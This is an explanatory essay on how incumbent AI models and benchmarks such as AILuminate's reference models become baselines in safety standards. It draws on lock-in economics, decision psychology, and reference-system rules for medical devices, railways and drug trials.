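# Why existing AI models and benchmarks become the reference points in safety standards

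## What it means for a model or a test to be a reference point

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) often judge a new system against systems that people already use. When the industry consortium MLCommons graded chatbots on its safety test AILuminate, OpenAI's GPT-4o received a grade of "Good". According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that grade means GPT-4o gave about as many unsafe answers as two small models that the public can download.

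If those two models had been safer, GPT-4o could have earned a lower grade for the same answers. MLCommons warns that a good grade indicates that a system is no riskier than the accessible models of the day, not that it is free of risk. Even that slightly overstates the system's safety, because a system can be graded "Good" with up to one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. Whoever sets the rule for picking the two small models therefore influences almost every grade. Company safety policies and European law depend on similar choices.

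### Benchmarks, reference models and system cards

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors rested a levelling rod on a horizontal groove in a surface and measured heights from that mark, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). In AI, a benchmark is a set of test data together with a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. The paper adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the combination as a shared framework for comparing models. A flawed test with hundreds of published scores therefore offers a basis for comparison that a careful test nobody runs does not. A reference benchmark is a test that a standard, a law or a research community uses by default.

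A reference model is an AI model, or a composite of several, that people use as a standard for judging the safety of another model. The model being graded is the system under test. A reference model can change over time. In their technical paper *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) expect their reference to become safer and so raise the level of safety expected of every other system.

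MLCommons draws its reference from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so other people can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Such models are convenient for comparison because a laboratory can keep a copy and repeat a test years later, whereas a company that offers its model only over the internet can change or withdraw it.

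Outsiders depend heavily on what developers publish about these closed models. A system card is a developer's description of an AI system's intended uses, its limitations and usually its safety test results. It covers the whole product, including any filters around the model, while the older model card covers the model alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers have adopted such documents unevenly, so some possible reference models are much better documented than others.

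### Four roles for an incumbent

An incumbent is a model or benchmark that is already in wide use when somebody writes a standard. It can serve as the comparator that testers measure a new model against. Testers used two small models as comparators when they graded GPT-4o.

Existing models can also set thresholds in law or policy. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly proposes intensive evaluation and outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them.

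Sometimes the reference point is a test. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, gave researchers a common way to compare programs that recognise images. Regulators also rely on such tests. Eriksson and colleagues note that the AI Act mentions benchmarks in its provisions on the accuracy of high-risk systems and on the classification of general-purpose models.

In the remaining role, a model serves as a judge that scores answers. AILuminate's official test contains 12,000 prompts, and paying people to read every system's answers would cost too much. A panel of language models therefore flags the answers that break the rules, and people check a small share of the results. Ghosh and colleagues considered Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, two models built to detect unsafe text, along with general-purpose models from the Llama and Mistral families. They use several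 judges because a single one might be biased towards its own developer's systems. They keep the final panel secret so that nobody can use the same judges to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

One family of models can have more than one role. MLCommons considered Llama and Mistral models as judges and also graded models from both families as systems under test. Distinguishing the roles still helps to locate a fault. If the comparator is unusually unsafe, every new model looks good beside it. A judge that is too strict marks more answers as unsafe for both the new model and the comparator, so the grade may hardly change.

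### Who is bound by what

References of all these kinds appear in documents with very different legal force.

| Kind of document | Example | Author | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Committees of the international bodies ISO and IEC; in Europe, CEN and CENELEC | Nobody by default; organisations adopt it by choice or under a contract |
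| Industry benchmark | AILuminate | An MLCommons working group | Nobody; developers and buyers decide whether to use it |
| Law | EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council | Every company and public body within its scope |
| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission convened | Companies that sign it |
| Company safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | The company itself, by its own promise |

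The right-hand column describes each document separately, but in practice one can add to the force of another. A company that follows a harmonised European standard, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The Code of Practice works in a similar way, but without that presumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and the EU's AI Office can assess signatories against it. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Even among these providers, duties vary with how their models compare with others. A signatory may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer", a category set out in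 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Ziosi and colleagues observe that the main ISO/IEC standards on AI risk primarily address narrow systems, because committees largely wrote them before general-purpose models arrived. Benchmarks and company frameworks have filled part of this gap in formal standards. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies pledged to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

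A reference model that engineers pick for a voluntary test can matter to people who had no part in the choice. Ghosh and colleagues name standards bodies and policymakers among the groups that AILuminate is meant to serve. A standards body that adopts the test also adopts its reference model, unless it chooses a different one.

### Absolute and relative criteria

An absolute criterion is a fixed limit on risk (the probability of harm combined with its severity) that does not depend on how safe other systems are. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

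A relative criterion sets the limit by reference to something else. Suppose that a tester puts 12,000 prompts to a chatbot and counts 300 unsafe answers, or 2.5%. Under an absolute limit of 0.1%, which allows 12 unsafe answers, the chatbot fails by a wide margin. Under a relative limit of one and a half times the reference model's count, everything turns on the reference:

| Unsafe answers from the reference model | Relative limit | Verdict on a chatbot with 300 |
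|---|---|---|
| 120 | 180 | Fails |
| 240 | 360 | Passes |
| 600 | 900 | Passes easily |

The chatbot's answers are identical in all three rows. AILuminate uses both approaches. Its lower four grades depend on how other systems perform, while "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers regardless. None of the fifteen systems on MLCommons' results page for version 1.0 had earned that grade.

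A fixed limit may avoid these shifts in the verdict, but it is very hard to apply to rare catastrophes, because somebody has to estimate the risk before comparing it with the limit. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, one would need about three billion hours without a failure. Nobody has a comparable record for terrorists using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, for example. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates for AI rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment, because there are few past incidents and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

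Agreeing on the limit would be difficult even with good estimates. In the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues survey, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. A company that chooses its own limit also has an incentive to produce estimates below it.

Comparison avoids some of this. Williams and colleagues argue that relative risk can allow meaningful comparisons even when absolute probabilities are uncertain. Many company frameworks now use a version of it called marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Comparison can also reduce the effect of measurement errors. AILuminate's judges wrongly flag many safe answers, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that they also wrongly flag the reference's answers, which substantially reduces the effect on grades.

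Comparing a new model with a reference model does not entirely remove the effect of judges' mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers and 3% of the new model's are unsafe, and that the judges also flag 2% of safe answers by mistake. The measured rates are then about 3% and 5%, so the new model appears to give unsafe answers about 1.7 times as often as the reference, when it actually gives them three times as often. The models look more alike than they are because the mistakes add about two percentage points to both rates. Mistakes that multiplied both rates by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged.

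A ratio also doesn't show how large the baseline is. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They therefore recommend stating increases in absolute terms. They add that, for many AI risks, it is still unclear whether the baseline should include the AI systems already on the market.

### Good, or merely first

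A relative criterion depends on evidence that the reference itself is safe, and that evidence can be thin. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method for comparing a proposed AI system with the process it would replace, starts from the problem that evaluators often lack a record of correct outcomes for either one. The paper finds this especially common with long-standing systems "deemed safe by convention". A comparison may then show that the new system is no worse than the existing one without showing that the existing one was safe enough.

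The incumbent may still be a good choice. People may keep a reference because they compared it with the alternatives and found it better, or because a long series of results makes new ones easier to interpret. They may also keep it because it was available when the first version of a standard was written, and switching later would be more trouble for each user than it was worth to them, a condition economists call lock-in. MLCommons' rule reflects some of both kinds of reason. It selects the two models with the best safety scores, which is a judgment of merit, but access limits the candidates to models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. One can ask of every model, test and judge in these roles whether it became the reference because it was good or because it was there first.

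## How standards lock in: the theory since 1985

Economists have argued since 1985 about whether standards survive because they are good or because they came first. Their main example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David used it to illustrate path dependence, the process by which early and sometimes accidental choices shape later ones.

### David's account of the keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. Its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing the brand name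 TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

QWERTY's early lead was small, with no more than about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other manufacturers soon found ways to do without typebars, which removed the reason for QWERTY. Some of them sold an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

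David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its keys, a dependence David calls technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, because QWERTY skills became more useful as more offices bought QWERTY machines, and the machines became more useful as more typists learned the layout. Finally, manufacturers could by then change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so it paid manufacturers to adapt their machines to the typists.

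David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into the "wrong system". His main evidence was a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how easily a small early lead decides an outcome, which a single history cannot show. He presented the model first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the article that made it famous, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. They weigh their own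 taste against the number of people who have already chosen each option.

The adopters could also be laboratories choosing a benchmark on which to publish results. Half of them value benchmark A at 10 and benchmark B at 6, perhaps because A is cheap to run. The other half value A at 6 and B at 10, perhaps because B is closer to how people use the systems. Each laboratory that has published a score on a benchmark adds 1 to that benchmark's value, because the next laboratory has one more result to compare with its own. The table shows the choices of laboratories that prefer B.

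| Earlier adoptions of A | Earlier adoptions of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 13 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| 8 | 3 | 14 | 13 | A |

If *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier adoptions of A and B, a laboratory that prefers B chooses A when 6 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, that is, when A leads by more than 4. Laboratories that prefer A choose it anyway, so from then on every laboratory chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it leads by more than 4.

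Until one side reaches that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, depending on which kind of laboratory happens to come next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, treats this as the classic problem of a gambler who plays until he goes broke or wins everything. If laboratories that face a tie keep to their own favourite, the process ends when one benchmark leads by five. From a level start, this takes 25 adoptions on average, and each benchmark is equally likely to win. A benchmark that gets two ahead has a 70% chance of becoming the standard.

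Neither benchmark in this example is better for every laboratory, but even if six in ten prefer B, A becomes the standard about 12% of the time. If each earlier adoption adds 2 instead of 1, a lead of three is enough to lock in a benchmark, and A's chance rises to about 23%. The more laboratories care about comparing their results, the less their opinion of the benchmarks themselves affects the outcome.

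Later improvements to B may not help either. Suppose A leads by eight adoptions to three, and thirty more laboratories choose A. Researchers then improve B, making it worth 20 more to everyone. A new laboratory that always preferred B values the improved version at 33 and A at 44, so it still chooses A. If the 41 earlier laboratories had all chosen B, the new laboratory would value the improved version at 71.

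In Arthur's theory, lock-in depends on increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur contrasts this with technologies like hydroelectric power, which has diminishing returns because it becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. When two options both have diminishing returns, newcomers tend to pick whichever has fallen behind, so early accidents cancel out and the market settles near an even split. Under increasing returns, the effects of early accidents persist, and small subsidies to the losing option have no effect once the other is far enough ahead.

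In another version of the model, all adopters have the same tastes and still end up with the worse option. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A and so does everyone after, although B would have been worth more to each newcomer than an equally adopted A once more than thirty had adopted it.

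Benchmarks fit Arthur's model imperfectly because a laboratory can run both A and B, which keeps the old comparisons and adds the better test. Lock-in should therefore be weaker where tests take few resources to run. A standards committee that names a single test or reference model comes closer to Arthur's assumptions. Benchmarks can also influence the systems people build. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks and particular types of models reinforce each other, at a time when much of the field competes on a handful of tests.

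### Network effects and excess inertia

A network effect is the benefit that each user of a product gets from its other users. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets in which buyers choose a product partly by how many others they expect to use it. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If most laboratories expect a benchmark to become the common one, they will report results on it and so make it common. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with rivals' products, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

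Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) asks when an industry would abandon an old standard for a better new one. If every firm knows that all the others would gain from switching together, they all switch. The last firm will switch once the rest have, the firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first. But firms often don't know what the others want. A firm that moderately prefers the new standard may then wait for another to switch first, and if they all wait, nobody switches even though everyone would gain. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

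In the two-firm version of Farrell and Saloner's model, communication removes the inertia when both firms want to switch, but can make it worse when only one does. A standards committee gives its members a place to talk, which should help them leave a test they all dislike, but may not help when the old test still suits some of them.

### What the typing evidence shows

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the claim that QWERTY was the wrong choice in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who defends much of the theory, accepts in his survey *Path Dependence* that the dramatic claims David cited came from dubious experiments.

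A US government study gave a very different result from the Navy's. The General Services Administration commissioned Earle Strong to find out whether typists should switch to Dvorak. According to Wikipedia's article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's typists needed 100 hours of training on the new layout to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside a matched group who practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak in typing speed or training speed.

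Strong's study shows whether experienced typists should switch, but which layout a beginner should learn is a slightly different question. The remaining disagreement on that question is fairly small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that give Dvorak's layout an advantage of at most 2% to 6%. Puffert prefers an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, who puts QWERTY about 10% behind the alternatives. Under either estimate, the claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days is not credible.

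How QWERTY came to dominate is less settled. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards won well-known speed contests and manufacturers competed vigorously. They inferred that manufacturers adopted QWERTY because it worked well. They also argued that sellers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves. Puffert replied that they gave no evidence that sellers did so in the years that mattered, whereas David showed that independent schools taught QWERTY.

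Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, has found support for parts of both accounts. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he reported that probability calculations strongly supported David's arguments. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he concluded that QWERTY and foreign variants such as AZERTY were highly efficient adaptations to the conditions in which they arose. These findings need not conflict, since a layout can suit the machines of 1873 and survive into the 1890s because typists have learned it.

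In a 2009 laboratory experiment on lock-in, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is evidence against the idea that markets easily settle on bad standards. It is weaker evidence about typists, because participants in a short experiment don't have years of practice to give up.

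### When lock-in counts as an error

Keeping a standard that is worse than an alternative may not be a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence by the kind of loss involved. The benchmark examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Degree | What happens | Example with benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | Laboratories settle on one of two equally good tests |
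| Second | The choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known at the time | A test stops separating good models from bad ones for reasons that nobody could foresee |
| Third | People could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not | Laboratories keep a weak test although a joint move to a better one would repay all its costs |

Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as an error. A critic of an established benchmark would therefore have to show that a better test exists, and that somebody knew it was better, or could have found out, while a change was still worthwhile. The critic would also have to show that there was a practicable way to make the change and that the gains would exceed all the costs, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. If that cost exceeds the gains, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that it is efficient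 to keep the existing benchmark.

They expect such errors to be rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can profit from it. In Arthur's example with identical adopters, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss once B had become more valuable than A. This is a good objection where somebody owns the technology. But nobody can charge later users of a free public benchmark, so a government or a charity might have to pay for the move to a better one.

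The history of video recorders shows how hard it is to tell whether a standard won on merit or because others had already adopted it. Arthur suggested that VHS beat Sony's Betamax because rental shops stocked more films for the more popular machine, even though many people thought Betamax had the better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape. When Betamax reached two hours of recording, VHS reached four, and VHS was soon outselling it in the United States. Puffert accepts that they refuted the claim that the worse format won. He adds that Michael Cusumano and colleagues found evidence that manufacturers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

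Defenders of path dependence mostly reply that Liebowitz and Margolis have set the wrong test. Puffert argues that the theory is most useful where people cannot foresee what each option will be worth, as is common with new technologies. David and Arthur use "lock-in" for a stable outcome that people cannot easily remedy, so showing that nobody could have remedied it doesn't refute them. Puffert also notes that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. Two standards may be equally efficient overall while one brings large profits to a particular firm. This matters for safety standards because a reference model can favour its developer even if a different choice would be no better for everyone else.

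Puffert's strongest example of a costly lock-in is the small coal wagon, which British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. He cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. The railways would have saved little until they replaced a large share of the wagons, but collieries owned many of them, and the law protected the collieries' rights. Replacement came only after the government nationalised both industries.

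Puffert thinks this may be a case of the third degree, but he is uncertain because Scott did not estimate what changing the law earlier would have cost. The obstacle was largely rules that had made sense in the previous century. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) similarly says that the information channels and codes organisations depend on are like durable equipment. A committee's agreed definitions, forms and test procedures could have the same effect, because changing one may require changing the others.

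### Experiments on sticking with a choice

In economic models, lock-in can occur even when adopters make no mistakes. Psychologists have found that people also favour existing options without good reason.

A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested its influence at a university theatre in Ohio. They randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Because the prices were assigned at random, the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price attended 4.11 plays on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. The difference faded in the second half.

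A questionnaire in the same paper is closer to a decision about a research project. Arkes and Blumer asked participants to imagine running an aircraft company that had nearly finished developing a plane when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 participants, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish it. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 participants whether they would spend the same sum on such a plane with nothing already invested, and only 10 said yes.

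In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the money was already in a particular investment and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when much of the money was already in it. From the results of several questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options were otherwise equally popular, 59% of people would choose the one presented as the status quo.

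Existing figures can also pull people's estimates towards them, an effect known as anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If an irrelevant number can shift estimates, the failure rate of a well-known model might influence what a committee regards as acceptable, though the committee would have reasons to think that figure relevant.

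Familiarity alone can make people like something more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed participants unfamiliar words between zero and 25 times, then asked them to guess how good or bad each word's meaning was. They guessed better meanings for words they had seen more often. He found similar effects with Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces. A researcher who has read about one benchmark in dozens of papers might trust it for the same reason, but judging a benchmark involves far more information than guessing the meaning of a strange word.

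### Telling a bias from a good reason to stay

A switching cost is what somebody must still spend to change to another model or test. Unlike a sunk cost, it is a good reason to hesitate. Suppose a laboratory has already spent £200,000 on software and training for an old benchmark. Moving to a better one would cost £90,000, with £50,000 for new software and £40,000 to retest earlier models so that their results remain comparable. The laboratory should move if it expects £120,000 of benefits from the better benchmark, but stay if it expects £70,000. The £200,000 is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision, except to the extent that having the old software makes it cheaper to keep using the old benchmark.

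Somebody who argues for keeping an old benchmark "because we have spent so much on it" makes a sunk-cost error, whether or not keeping it is the right decision. An observer who sees only that the laboratory kept the benchmark cannot tell whether the decision was right. This is even harder to judge when switching would make results less comparable, because that loss may be impossible to express in money. If a developer has withdrawn an earlier model, nobody can test it on the new benchmark, so switching permanently breaks the series of results.

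Keeping an existing benchmark can also be sensible for each laboratory but bad for all of them together. A laboratory that switches alone can no longer compare its results with the others', though they could rebuild those comparisons if they all switched together. Persuading individual researchers to ignore sunk costs would not solve that problem. The laboratories would need to agree to switch at the same time, or all report results on both benchmarks for a period.

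No published study appears to have measured sunk-cost effects, status quo bias, anchoring or mere exposure in AI standards committees or in researchers' choice of benchmarks. The experiments make such effects plausible there, but their size could differ among specialists who discuss a decision for months and have to defend it to others. Researchers could test for status quo bias by giving committee members the same information about two benchmarks, including the time and money needed to switch, and randomly varying which one appears in the existing draft.

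## How older safety regimes chose their reference systems

Regulators compared new products with existing ones long before anyone evaluated chatbots. The rules for American medical devices, European railways and new drugs all let a company gain approval by showing that its product compares well with something already in use. They differ on who picks the existing product and how much worse the new one may be. Small permitted declines can add up if each approved product becomes the reference for the next.

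### Medical devices and their predicates

Before 1976, companies could sell most medical devices in the United States without first showing the government that they were safe. The Medical Device Amendments of that year gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review new devices, but let those already on sale stay on the market. A company with a new version of an old device would have faced tests that its established competitors had not faced, so Congress allowed the company to sell the new version if it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing device.

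This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. It mainly serves class II devices, which the FDA considers moderately risky. High-risk devices belong to class III and generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence. Under 510(k), the manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, according to *Trends in Urogynecology*. The comparison then works roughly as follows:

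1. The manufacturer picks a predicate, which is a legally marketed device to compare with its own.
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use.
3. If their technology differs, the FDA considers whether the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do, the device cannot take this route.
4. The FDA decides whether the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

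Once the FDA has cleared a device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate. A device can therefore reach the market through a long series of comparisons that starts with a product nobody tested in patients. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* notes that the FDA rarely requires independent clinical evidence for devices in such a series. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a study that found published research on only 17.5% of 1,000 randomly chosen 510(k) devices.

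### From hernia mesh to vaginal mesh

Surgical meshes for pelvic organ prolapse show how such a chain can go wrong. In this condition, weakened supporting tissue lets organs such as the bladder or bowel press into the vagina. Surgeons had used polypropylene mesh successfully to repair hernias, and *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* explains that they came to regard prolapse as a comparable kind of hernia.

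*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces pelvic meshes back to the ProteGen sling. ProteGen's own predicate was Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. In 1999 guidance, the FDA asked mesh manufacturers for data on tensile and burst strength, but not on how a mesh withstood repeated strain. Researchers knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor at the time, so a new mesh could match its predicate on every measurement without anybody knowing whether those were the right measurements.

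ProteGen left the market after complications mounted. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* reports that complications of such products included mesh wearing through the vaginal wall in 10% of cases, which can lead to infection, chronic pain and death. Later meshes kept their approvals, which rested on ProteGen's 1997 clearance. US law allows a device to serve as a predicate after its manufacturer has withdrawn it, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

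The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for prolapse in 2001, and manufacturers later developed an estimated 100 synthetic meshes, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. The FDA warned doctors and patients about complications in October 2008. It proposed moving meshes for vaginal prolapse repair into class III in 2014 and did so in 2016. Manufacturers then had to provide clinical evidence for both new meshes and those already on sale.

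Other devices besides mesh have had troubled predicates. The scoping review cites research in which 4.3% of 510(k) devices had a predicate that was under recall at the time. Devices whose predicates had been recalled were also more likely to be recalled later. Faults may pass from one design to the next, or some types of device may be riskier, so that both the predicate and its successor are more likely to fail.

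In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale before 1976, so equivalence to them was little evidence of safety or effectiveness. The committee recommended replacing the process, though it did not claim that cleared devices were dangerous. The FDA answered that it should improve 510(k) rather than eliminate it. AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' association, argued that abandoning the process would be bad for patients.

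The FDA has since concentrated on improving the comparison. In 2018 it announced plans to steer manufacturers towards predicates no more than ten years old. The following year it began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet its performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. Draft guidance from 2023 advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. These changes address the weakness that the mesh chain exposed, but manufacturers do not have to follow guidance, and the FDA may have cleared a newer predicate by comparing it with an old one.

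### European railways and the proven system

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues describe the principle as prominent in European transport regulation.

"Globally" refers to the system as a whole. Suppose an existing metro line causes three deaths per decade from collisions and one from falls at platforms. A new line likely to cause one death from collisions and two from falls would satisfy GAMAB, because its total is three rather than four, even though its platforms are more dangerous.

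*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets more detailed rules for comparing railway systems. A railway company, manufacturer or other "proposer" of a change first decides whether it is significant for safety. The proposer considers how badly the new system could fail, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the change could be monitored or reversed. It must also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones.

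For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do so by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A reference system must meet these conditions:

- Experience in use has shown that its safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will happen.
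- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational and environmental conditions.

A railway that wants to install barriers at its level crossings might find a model that has worked well for ten years on another line. If that line carries slow freight trains and the new site has fast passenger trains, the operating conditions probably differ too much for the model to serve as a reference. A similar requirement for medical devices might have excluded hernia mesh as a reference for pelvic mesh, because the two are used in different parts of the body and under different strains.

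If the barriers on the other line qualify, the railway can accept the risks they cover without estimating them again, and can take its safety requirements from the older system's analyses or safety record. If the new barriers use different control software, the railway must show that they are at least as safe as the old ones, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. If it can't, it must add safety measures to deal with the difference.

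The proposer still has considerable freedom. It chooses how to show that a risk is acceptable, and the body that assesses its work must not impose a different method. This body may even belong to the same organisation, as long as it is independent and competent. The proposer can also disagree with parts of the assessment, but must document its reasons.

As with aircraft failures, a clean record proves little about rare accidents. Even if 100 level crossings go ten years without an accident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one accident per crossing every 330 years. A replacement could be several times as dangerous as the old barriers, and the accident record might not show it for years.

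### How a drug trial uses an existing drug

Drug regulators often face an ethical problem that railway regulators do not. The clearest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, but doctors can't give a placebo to patients with a deadly infection if an effective drug already exists. Researchers may therefore run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is not much worse than the existing one, known as the active control. A slightly less effective drug may still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

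*New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains how such a trial works. The manufacturer uses earlier trials to estimate how effective the active control is. It then chooses a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors would find acceptable, and randomly assigns patients to the two drugs. The new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the margin.

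Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 78%, and the margin is ten percentage points. If the confidence interval runs from seven points worse to three points better, the new drug passes. In a smaller trial with the same cure rates, the interval might run from 12 points worse to eight points better. The new drug would then fail, because a loss of more than ten points remains plausible.

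The margin can be generous even when it follows the usual guidelines. Regulators typically ask that a new treatment preserve at least half of the active control's effect. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) applies this rule to a product that prevents 95% of infections. A new product must then prevent more than 77.6%. This is well over half of 95% because statisticians usually measure the effect as the logarithm of the relative risk, and halving that logarithm means taking the square root of the relative risk. The old product leaves 5% of infections, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.224, so a new product could leave almost 22.4% of infections, nearly four and a half times as many as the old one.

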